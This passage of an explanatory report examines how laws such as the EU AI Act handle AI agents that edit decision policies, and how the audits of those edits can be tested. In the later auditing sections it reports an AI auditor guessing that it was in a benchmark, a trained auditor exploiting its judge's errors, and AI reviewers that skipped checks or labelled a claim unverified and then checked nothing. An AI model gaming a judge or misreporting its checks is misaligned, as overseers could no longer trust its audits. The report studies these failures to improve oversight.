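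A decision policy also has to be part of an AI system for the Act to apply. The Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) exclude systems that only follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". A scoring table that an agent wrote doesn't fit that exclusion, but an operator could argue that a fixed table infers nothing and so isn't an AI system, whoever wrote it, and the Act's text doesn't settle the point.

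Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, logging and human oversight. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using the system (European Commission, *Article 43*).

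The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. If a lender's agent adds applicants' postcodes to a credit-scoring policy and nobody planned this, the change is probably a substantial modification, because postcodes can stand in for ethnic origin and so affect compliance with the requirements on bias. Correcting a spelling mistake in a refusal letter would not be one.

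Article 43 has an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a loop that edits and releases a policy by itself better than an agent whose edits wait for staff approval. It would be odd to treat the agent more strictly because staff approve its edits. The definition of a substantial modification may avoid this problem, since it excludes planned changes to any kind of system.

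In either case, the provider needs a specific plan. A list of the settings the agent may change, with tested limits for each, would be much easier to defend than a statement like "The agent may improve the scoring rules", which describes almost nothing that anyone could have assessed.

### Self-assessment, outside assessment and responsibility

The provider assesses its own system for every Annex III use except biometrics. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, and whether the system's design matches that documentation. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside assessor called a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards or specifications. So if an agent edits a policy for credit, hiring or welfare benefits, the provider decides whether the edit is substantial and then whether the edited system passes. The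 Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and clarifies that including an AI safety component doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Manufacturers can still assess their own products if product law allows it and they apply standards or specifications that also cover the AI Act's requirements. Jacobs, Kuch and Deu criticise this reliance on product law in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, arguing that the resulting risk classes don't take adequate account of AI-specific risks.

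The Omnibus moved most requirements for AI in machinery out of the Act and required the Commission to add equivalent ones to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves a machine's performance, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. This test would determine whether the steel-rolling controllers described earlier count as safety components, since they aim at efficient production but also determine the forces on the mill.

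An edit can also shift responsibility to the customer, because under Article 25 a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system and has its own agent rewrite the policy, the bank may have to carry out the new assessment, and the seller is no longer the provider of that version. The Omnibus requires the seller to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the bank access for testing. A seller is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

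Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies a tool "used or integrated in" a high-risk system. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider will get. It is less clear whether the requirement covers the supplier of an agent that wrote the policy but plays no part in running it.

### Postponed dates and older systems

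None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union says it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and setting up national authorities was delayed.

Systems already in use on the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules until their designs change significantly. A recital in the original Act treats a "significant change" as in substance the same as a substantial modification. One edit by an agent could therefore subject an older system to all the high-risk duties at once. A lender whose scoring system was running in November 2027 would have a strong reason to keep later edits small, or to describe them as small. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even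 if they never change.

Once the duties apply, a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized companies. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify a substantial modification. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A provider could keep the required log and still be unable to show that an edit was minor.

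### Approving edits in advance: medical devices

American medical-device law has more developed rules for planned changes. Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a change meets that test. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

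The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that they have three parts: a description of each planned modification, the manufacturer's methods for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The assessment should cover the combined effect of all the modifications and the effect of each one separately, which helps protect against a long series of small edits.

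Suppose a hospital tool warns staff about possible sepsis. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every three months, as long as each version detects at least 85% of cases in a specified test and raises false alarms for no more than 10% of other patients. An agent could try many changes, and the manufacturer could release any version that passed. The plan would not allow the manufacturer to release a version that detected only 83% of cases, and extending the tool to children would need a new application.

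This arrangement suits an editing agent because the regulator can examine the limits once instead of every edit. But it relies heavily on the test, and luck will inflate the scores if the manufacturer keeps reusing the same patients' records, so the plan should specify where new test data will come from. The FDA also expects the plan to describe specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, so a plan that lets an agent rewrite the whole policy would be hard to get approved.

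### Validation in American banks

For 15 years, American banks worked under guidance called SR 11-7. It recommended that banks have models validated by people with some independence from the developers, and that they review each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April. Two other bank regulators issued the same text, and they expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

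Under the new guidance, a bank should still, in most cases, validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need can use the model earlier if it takes precautions, such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. After that, how often the bank validates the model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance does not set a minimum size of edit that requires a new validation, and it no longer includes the yearly review.

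The guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need enough knowledge to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get the model changed. They don't have to belong to a separate department, because the guidance gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation. That is reasonable, but it makes independence harder for an outsider to verify. Regulators will not subject a bank to "supervisory criticism" just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

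The exclusions matter even more for edited policies. The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, simple arithmetic, or fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Consider three parts of a bank's fraud system:

- An agent that edits the system is outside the guidance.
- A conventional classifier that the agent trains is inside it, because the guidance still covers statistical models and other non-generative AI.
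- Extra rules that the agent adds to adjust the classifier's scores could be on either side, since they are fixed rules but may rest on statistical analysis.

A bank could therefore reduce validation by moving decisions from the classifier into the rules, even if customers got the same results. The guidance leaves controls on excluded tools to the bank's own risk management.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also announced that it and the other two regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned.

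### Trading algorithms and the Knight Capital failure

EU rules on automated trading deal with edits much more directly. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and must keep the test environment separate from live trading. The testing methods must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release.

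The same regulation requires a review before any material change to the live trading system, and bigger changes need a closer review. The firm must record when it made the change, what it changed, who made the change and who approved it. The drafters evidently had human programmers in mind, and the regulation doesn't specify whom to name when an AI agent wrote the edit. Firms could sensibly record both the agent's exact version and the employee who gave it the task.

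These checks are mostly internal. The firm's risk managers prepare a validation report every year, and its internal auditors, if it has any, review it. The firm must also set limits on orders and positions before deployment and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

A 2012 case at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows why checking the new code isn't enough, though no AI agent was involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the case in an October 2013 order.

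Knight had written new code for the system that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The new code reused a flag, an on-off signal, that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed. On the morning of 1 August, the flag activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had been filled.

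In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff later made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old function there too.

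Even if the new code had passed a thorough test, the loss would still have happened. Comparing the approved version's fingerprint with that of the software on each server would have shown within seconds that a server was missing the new code. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, much less than the trading loss.

### Public bodies and their reviewers

US federal agencies follow a memorandum, M-25-21, that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review it. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply unless they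 grant a waiver.

The memorandum also requires continued monitoring and a plan for reassessment, but it doesn't require an independent review of every edit. If an agent edits a benefits agency's policy every week, the agency might have its reviewer check only the first version and whichever version is in use on the next scheduled review date.

Canada involves outsiders more often. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions in federal departments. A department first completes a questionnaire that puts the system on one of four impact levels. From the second level up, it has to get a peer review before using the system, normally from qualified experts, who may come from a university, another public body or a contractor. At the highest level it needs at least two experts. The department publishes the review or a plain-language summary.

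Publication gives applicants and journalists something to examine, which few of the other regimes do. The department must update its questionnaire when the system's function or scope changes, but many edits change neither. For example, an agent could change the weight a visa-sorting policy gives to travel history while the policy still sorts the same applications for the same purpose.

### The White House accord covers developers' models

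The most prominent new promise of outside auditing doesn't reach these policies at all. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading figures from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it provides for four layers of checking:

1. Controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
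2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from 4 December in The Jerusalem Post, gives the first dates. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments are voluntary, and Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding.

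The accord covers the developers' frontier models, not the decision policies that customers write with them. If a lender uses one of these models to rewrite its credit rules, the developer's auditor might check whether the model hacks into other systems, but would have no duty to check the lender's rules and probably wouldn't know they exist. The developer's audit is therefore very little evidence about the lender's policy.

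### How frequent small edits can escape review

The table compares the regimes. "Checker" means whoever has to examine the changed policy or system, not the authority that might investigate later.

| Regime | Trigger for a new check | Checker | Required or expected evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027 or August 2028) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | The provider in most cases; an outside body for some biometrics and products | Technical documentation, quality management records | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
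| US medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer if an approved plan covers the change; otherwise the FDA may have to review it | Tests and limits in the plan, or a new application | Enforcement such as seizure or a court order |
| US bank models | No fixed trigger; depends on the model and its changes | Objective experts inside or outside the bank | Review of the design, comparison with real outcomes | None for ignoring the guidance alone |
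| EU trading algorithms | A substantial update or material change | A person chosen by senior management | Test results, record of the change and its approval | National maximum fines of at least €5 million or 10% of turnover |
| US federal high-impact AI | A new use, or a scheduled reassessment | The agency, including a reviewer who didn't develop the system | Tests, impact assessment | The agency must stop using the system |
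| Canadian federal decisions | A new system; a change in function or scope for the impact questionnaire | The department, with expert reviewers from the second impact level up | Questionnaire, published peer review | Administrative measures within government |
| White House accord | Not tied to edits of customers' policies | The developer's internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Evidence that the developer's controls work | None |

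Words such as "substantial", "material" and "significant" leave room for judgement. That is reasonable when a company changes its software twice a year, but it works less well when an agent can propose hundreds of changes overnight.

Suppose a lender treats an edit as substantial if it changes the outcome for more than 2% of 10,000 test applicants. Its agent makes one edit a week for 26 weeks, and each changes the outcome for 100 applicants, or 1%, so no edit triggers a check. If every edit affects different people, 26% of applicants end up with a different outcome than under the original policy. If each edit picks its 100 applicants at random, some outcomes change back, but about 20% still differ at the end.

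The lender can catch this drift by comparing each candidate with the last version that went through a full check. With the same 2% limit, and edits that affect different people, the third edit would trigger a new assessment. The lender should count changed decisions instead of changed lines of code, because raising a single cut-off from 600 to 620 could turn away thousands of applicants. Setting a fixed date for a full check also helps, since the check then doesn't depend on anyone's view of an edit. For example, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit at least once a year.

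A serious change can still fall under an overall limit. An edit that changes only 50 of the 10,000 decisions is well under the 2% limit, but all 50 could be new refusals of single parents. The lender needs separate limits for the groups the policy could treat unfairly. It also needs a rule that some edits, such as adding a new kind of personal information, always get a full check.

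## How can anyone tell whether the audit would have caught a fault?

Suppose an auditor fully checks a lender's edited credit policy and reports no faults. Either the policy is sound or the audit missed something, and the report looks the same in both cases. To decide how much to trust it, the lender needs to know how often this kind of audit finds real faults and how often it reports faults that aren't there.

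### What a clean report is worth

An operator can test an audit on policies it already knows to be faulty or sound. Suppose it plants a fault in each of 20 policies, mixes them with 50 sound ones, and doesn't tell the auditor which are which. The audit flags 12 of the 20 faulty policies, so its detection rate (the share of faulty policies it flags) is 60%. It also flags 3 of the 50 sound ones, so its false-alarm rate (the share of sound policies it flags) is 6%.

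The chance that a policy is faulty despite a clean report also depends on how common faults were to begin with. If 20% of edited policies have a serious fault, 1,000 policies include 200 faulty ones and 800 sound ones. The audit passes 80 of the faulty policies and 752 of the sound ones, so 80 of the 832 clean reports (9.6%) are wrong. A clean report therefore roughly halves the chance that the lender's policy has a serious fault, from 20% to 9.6%.

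| Faulty before the audit | Faulty after a clean report | Faulty after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 34% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 71% |
| 50% | 30% | 91% |

Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate is much use alone, because an audit can catch every fault by flagging every policy, or avoid false alarms by flagging none.

Twenty planted faults are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. If 20% of policies are faulty before the audit, the chance that a policy with a clean report is faulty could be from about 5% to 15%.

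### Why planted faults can flatter an audit

A planted fault should resemble a mistake the editing agent might make. In a hotel's price table, the operator could swap the weak-market and strong-market prices for the last week before the stay, or remove the price rise that applies when few rooms are left. The operator should plant these faults in copies of the policy that can't be deployed.

Even realistic-looking planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of chip designs written as code. On the same designs, the reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs but 28 of 504 real ones, which other language models had made while writing the designs. This may be because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. If the lender's audit finds 60% of planted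 faults but only 40% of real ones, the risk of a fault after a clean report is 13.8%, not the 9.6% calculated from the planted faults.

Detection rates differ so much between tasks that an operator can't rely on a rate measured in another field. The best AI reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) found only 27% of the errors planted in 115 scientific papers. Rates also vary with the kind of fault. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had a language model check the briefs. The model caught 89% of the errors in which one company's figure appeared under another's name, because these left a visible duplicate. For other kinds of error, the rate was 44% to 67%.

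An audit can reject a faulty policy for the wrong reason, so *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests AI judges on research claims, counts correct verdicts and correctly identified faults separately. Scoring can also penalize an audit for a correct finding. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in existing material and counted any finding other than those errors as a false alarm, even if it correctly identified a defect that was already there.

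An AI auditor may also realise that it is being tested. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes audits of real software. In 15 of its 18 audits, one model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a benchmark and speculated about planted defects or which known issues would count as the right answers. An auditor that expects planted faults may search harder than usual, so the operator should mix planted faults into ordinary work.

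Another good way to test an audit is to run it on past mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tests an AI auditor on 12 defects that a benchmark's authors had confirmed. A hotel could do the same with pricing errors from earlier years. However, these tests include only faults that somebody found, so they probably leave out the ones that are hardest to find.

### Placebo inputs and sound policies

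A placebo input contains nothing for the audit to find. For example, an operator can submit two identical copies of a policy as the versions before and after an edit. If the auditor reports that the edit made the policy riskier, the operator has caught a false alarm without knowing whether the policy is good.

Another kind of placebo, like the shuffled diagnostics in the hotel study, replaces the auditor's evidence with test results from a different policy. If the auditor's conclusions stay the same, it probably isn't using the results.

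To measure false alarms in general, the operator needs policies known to be sound. The chip reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rejected 21% to 22% of correct designs, and false alarms were their main weakness. If the lender's audit had a 21% false-alarm rate, only about 42% of its flags would be right. Staff who find that most flags are mistaken may stop reading them.

Examples labelled as sound can be faulty, though. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) counted 195 cases in which AI reviewers rejected a program that the answer key listed as correct. The researchers later found defects in the program in 137 of those cases. They already knew the results when they checked, and some programs remained ambiguous, but errors in the answer key had clearly made the reviewers look worse than they were.

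The easiest test is to run the same audit again. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), an AI reviewer examined 112 correct diagrams of arguments. It objected to 11 of them, and its verdict on 6.2% of the diagrams changed across three identical requests.

### What a second team can add

If a second team repeats an audit without seeing the first team's findings, the overlap between their lists helps estimate how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 15 faults in a policy, the second finds 12, and 9 are on both lists. The first team found 9 of the second team's 12, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the faults, there are 15/0.75 = 20 in total. Together the teams found 18, so they missed about two. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate assumes that the teams miss faults independently, which is often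 wrong.

A second audit can also concentrate on cases that passed the first. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-tested 4,487 pieces of AI-written code that had passed the fixed tests of five programming benchmarks. An auditing agent compared each piece with the written task and wrote new tests for requirements it suspected the code had missed. A new test counted only if a known correct solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour. Of the 4,487 pieces, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test.

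A cheaper version audited a random sample of submissions and ran the resulting tests on all the others for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the failures that the full version found, at 15.4% of the cost. An operator could use this approach for a chain of hotels with similar policies. But Yao and colleagues needed a correct solution to check each new test, which an operator without a benchmark policy doesn't have.

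Repeating a study can also correct exaggerated results. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeats an earlier study in which a filter removed more than half of the reviewers' false rejections on every benchmark. This time the filter removed 31.8%, although there were far fewer false rejections to remove.

### When the audit's own software is wrong

A second team that reuses the first team's software will repeat its errors. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, show how such errors can produce believable results. They were auditing five safety benchmarks with two language models, which gave ten results. They edited the benchmark questions and checked whether each model's score changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't. Along the way they found five kinds of failure in their own software, none of them visible in the final numbers:

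1. **Edits that had no effect.** One program relabelled the answer options, but the scoring code was in another file and built its own version of the question. The model saw the original labels every time, so its answers would have looked reassuringly stable.
2. **Unreadable answers.** The software could interpret only 44% of one model's answers on one benchmark and counted the rest as wrong.
3. **Wrong scoring.** One model scored 0.99 on a test of bias, which looked like excellent fairness. In fact, the software had counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice.
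4. **Wrong margins of error.** The calculation treated a model's answers to the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated.
5. **A measure that didn't suit the test.** In one benchmark, a fair model should give the same answer when a question names a different social group. The audit's measure treated a lack of change as a bad sign.

The team introduced one of these errors while repairing another. The new scoring code checked only the model's 50 most likely next words. For most questions in one benchmark, neither possible answer was among the 50, so the code used a default answer. Two of the measures came out as exactly zero, and the team found the cause only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

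None of the ten results counted as confirmed, and none could have, because confirmation required passing six checks and the team had so far put only four into practice. Three results came from benchmarks that didn't fit the method, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, and two failed numerical checks. The last two passed all four checks in operation. The lack of confirmed results is therefore partly due to the study's own rules and doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad.

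This is one team's experience with two small models, so it can't show how common such errors are. But the steel-rolling audit tool had hidden faults too, including a false proof that covered all 174 controllers. Li and colleagues suggest that every audit publish a history of the errors found in its own software. For each error, the history would give the wrong number readers would have seen, the corrected number, and a test that fails on the old code. An empty history could mean that the software had no errors or that the auditor didn't look for them.

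Planted faults can expose some of these problems. An auditor who wants to know whether a hotel's prices react to the market should test one policy that ignores the market and another that reacts strongly to it. If both get the same result, the audit software probably isn't changing the market.

### How independent is the auditor?

Many organisations now use AI agents as auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that checking an AI auditor for conflicts of interest, the usual test of independence, isn't enough. An agent from an outside firm may use the same language model as the agent it audits and so have the same weaknesses. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

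| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited agent or its operators | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The audited agent |
| 1 | A second team with the same managers | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | The operator or the company that provides the model |
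| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator pays | At most a cloud service | The model provider, by inventing records before anyone else has a copy |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, which also pays | No AI component; the audit includes fixed checks that anyone can rerun | Nobody, unless the secure hardware fails |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A regulator's auditor that uses the audited system's model and relies on that system's account gets a 0, even if the regulator has strong legal powers. If the operator won't disclose which model it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. A person who redoes a check by hand shares none of the listed components with the AI, so that check gets a 3 for this part.

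The lowest grade is easy to understand, but two audits can both get a 1 overall even though one has a single weakness and the other is weak in every respect. The report should therefore give all three grades.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

The second grade matters because similar checkers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose an editing agent checks its own change to a hotel's prices, and an auditing agent built on the same language model checks it again. Both might misread "strong market" in the hotel's written rules in the same way, resulting in a shared miss.

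Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering, where it describes backup equipment that fails for the same reason as the main equipment. Let c be the probability that a common cause makes both checkers miss a fault. When there is no common cause, each misses it independently with probability q. The chance that one checker misses the fault is

p = c + (1 − c)q,

and the chance that both miss it is

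c + (1 − c)q².

Suppose checkers of the same kind all miss the same 20% of faults (c = 0.2), and each independently misses 10% of the rest (q = 0.1). One checker then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of faults, and two checkers both miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8%. If their misses were independent across all faults, both would miss only 0.28 × 0.28 = 7.8%. With k checkers of this kind, the share that all of them miss is c + (1 − c)qᵏ, which never falls below 20%.

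| Checkers | All miss, with a common cause | All miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 0.2% |

A different kind of auditor can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, even if it is much worse on its own. Adding an auditor that misses 70% of faults, for reasons unrelated to why the first auditor misses them, would reduce the share that escapes to 0.28 × 0.7 = 19.6%. That is slightly lower than any number of auditors like the first could achieve.

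Shared misses also make the estimate of total faults from two teams' overlapping findings too low. With 100 faults, each of the two similar checkers would find 72, and about 65 would be on both lists. The estimated total would be about 80, which leaves out the 20 that neither checker could find.

People working independently can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A fixed rule-checking program can also share an error with the agent it checks if the same person misunderstood the requirements for both.

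### Nine judges, about two votes

Evidence on how strongly AI checkers' errors are related is still indirect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an earlier study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes. The usual formula for the number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges with two effective votes have a correlation of about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would carry only 2.3. Those judges were rating AI-generated text, not auditing, so their correlation may not carry over.

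Agreement can be just as misleading when the checkers report a fault. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some told to look for objections, all agreed that there was a security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

The 20% floor in the example depends on the assumption that some faults are invisible to every checker of that kind. The correlation between pairs of checkers can't show whether such faults exist. If each checker misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44, the common-cause model predicts that nine checkers would all miss the same 4.6% of faults. A model in which some faults are harder to catch than others fits the same pairwise figures, but predicts 0.9% for nine checkers and no floor. To find out which model is closer to the truth, an operator would have to give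 the same planted faults to at least three checkers and record which ones each missed.

Many of the paper's most quotable numbers depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose. For example, they calculate that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family would catch and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that left a record in ordinary logs. This assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have a common cause and that the team reports 60% of what the agent finds. With other plausible values, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

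They also compare two ways of improving the audit. Both need tamper-evident records, because with ordinary logs some faults leave no trace and the worst-case figure stays at zero. With such records, hiring an outside firm that uses the same model family raises the figure to 8.9%, while keeping the internal team but giving it different technology raises it to 51.6%, or to 30.6% under another reading of their assumptions. The conclusion that different technology can matter more than a different employer seems reasonable, but nobody has measured these percentages in a real audit.

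### Testing an auditing agent

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to audit a larger one that books flights. The booking assistant had to follow 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and getting the customer's confirmation before booking. Each auditor posed as a customer and tried to get the assistant to break as many different rules as possible. In 50 conversations, the best of the trained auditors exposed violations of 12 rules. An untrained auditor with about seven times as many parameters exposed violations of 7, and a fixed script exposed 1.

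Unlike the figure for planted faults, these 12 rules out of 20 aren't a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the 20 the assistant would ever break. The auditors may have missed anywhere from zero to eight faults.

Some of the reported violations were also false. During training, an AI judge decided whether the assistant had broken four of the rules. When two of the researchers labelled 208 cases by hand, they agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge matched them in only 39.6% of cases. Under one training method, the auditor had learned to exploit the judge's errors. The judge's flags for a missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a fixed check confirmed none of these flags. After the researchers replaced the judge with fixed checks, the best auditors' total fell from 12 rules to 11, while the untrained auditor's stayed at 7.

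The auditors also left much of the assistant's behaviour untested. In one set of conversations, the assistant made 461 flight searches but only three bookings and no cancellations. The auditor couldn't test the limit on passengers per booking in conversations that never reached the booking stage. A simulated customer that tried to complete its bookings exposed 12 rules under the fixed checks, one more than the trained auditors did. An audit of a hotel's price table could have the same gap if the test episodes rarely reached the states where the faults were. The auditor should report which states the tests reached as well as how many faults they found.

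A false description of the editing agent's record can also make an AI auditor check less. In Lijo's main experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let none through. When the prompt falsely gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the reviewer to treat the claim as unverified barely helped, because in 26 of 40 cases it described the claim as unverified and then checked nothing.

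The reviewer was acting rationally, because the prompt also put a cost on each check, and at a 3% error rate a full check cost more than it saved. But an operator that tells the auditor about its agent's impressive record could weaken the audit in the same way. Removing such claims from the auditor's file is safer. Lijo cites a study of AI code reviewers in which removing misleading descriptions restored detection.

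People who would have to act on such audits want the auditing agents tested too. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shops. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", meaning agents that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The practitioners wanted to know whether an agent's attacks were up to date and varied, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. If an operator updates the auditing agent between two audits, a fall in the number of faults found may come from the new auditor rather than a better policy. Running both versions on the same planted faults would help show which.

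### What human reviewers can keep up with

Putting a person in charge doesn't solve the problem if that person mostly accepts the AI's verdict. Park and colleagues also had 71 students look for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI help. By the students' own judgement, their average rate of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with AI help. But when an AI detector flagged a failure, the students recorded the same failure type 96% of the time. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word.

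The study shows that the students rarely departed from what the AI gave them. It can't show how many errors they accepted, because nobody independently checked their verdicts. The detector may often have been right, though some students complained that it flagged harmless behaviour. An organisation that counts such a review as a separate human check may have only the AI's check. It could ask reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's, and then compare the two.

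Human reviewers are also less reliable when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss targets more often when targets seldom appear. That research is old and didn't involve AI, but a reviewer who has approved 200 good edits in a row is in a similar position. Planting an occasional fault in the reviewer's normal queue would make faults less rare and measure how often the reviewer catches them.

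The volume of AI output makes this harder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of proposed code changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

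The company filled the gap mainly with automated review, which rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. On these figures, about 61 of every 100 changes at the start had no written human comment. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 at the start, and about 245 of them had no such comment, four times as many.

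The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. That is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues treat it as only a coarse measure of quality, because a company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. A bad pricing or lending policy may cause no crash or error message, so its operator could take much longer to notice the problem.

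## Who supervises the auditors, and does supervision make audits more truthful?

An auditor may find a fault and have a reason not to report it. A hotel chain that wants an outside audit of its price tables usually chooses the audit firm, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. If the firm reports serious faults, the chain may hire a more lenient firm next year. The six companies in the White House accord will also hire their own auditors.

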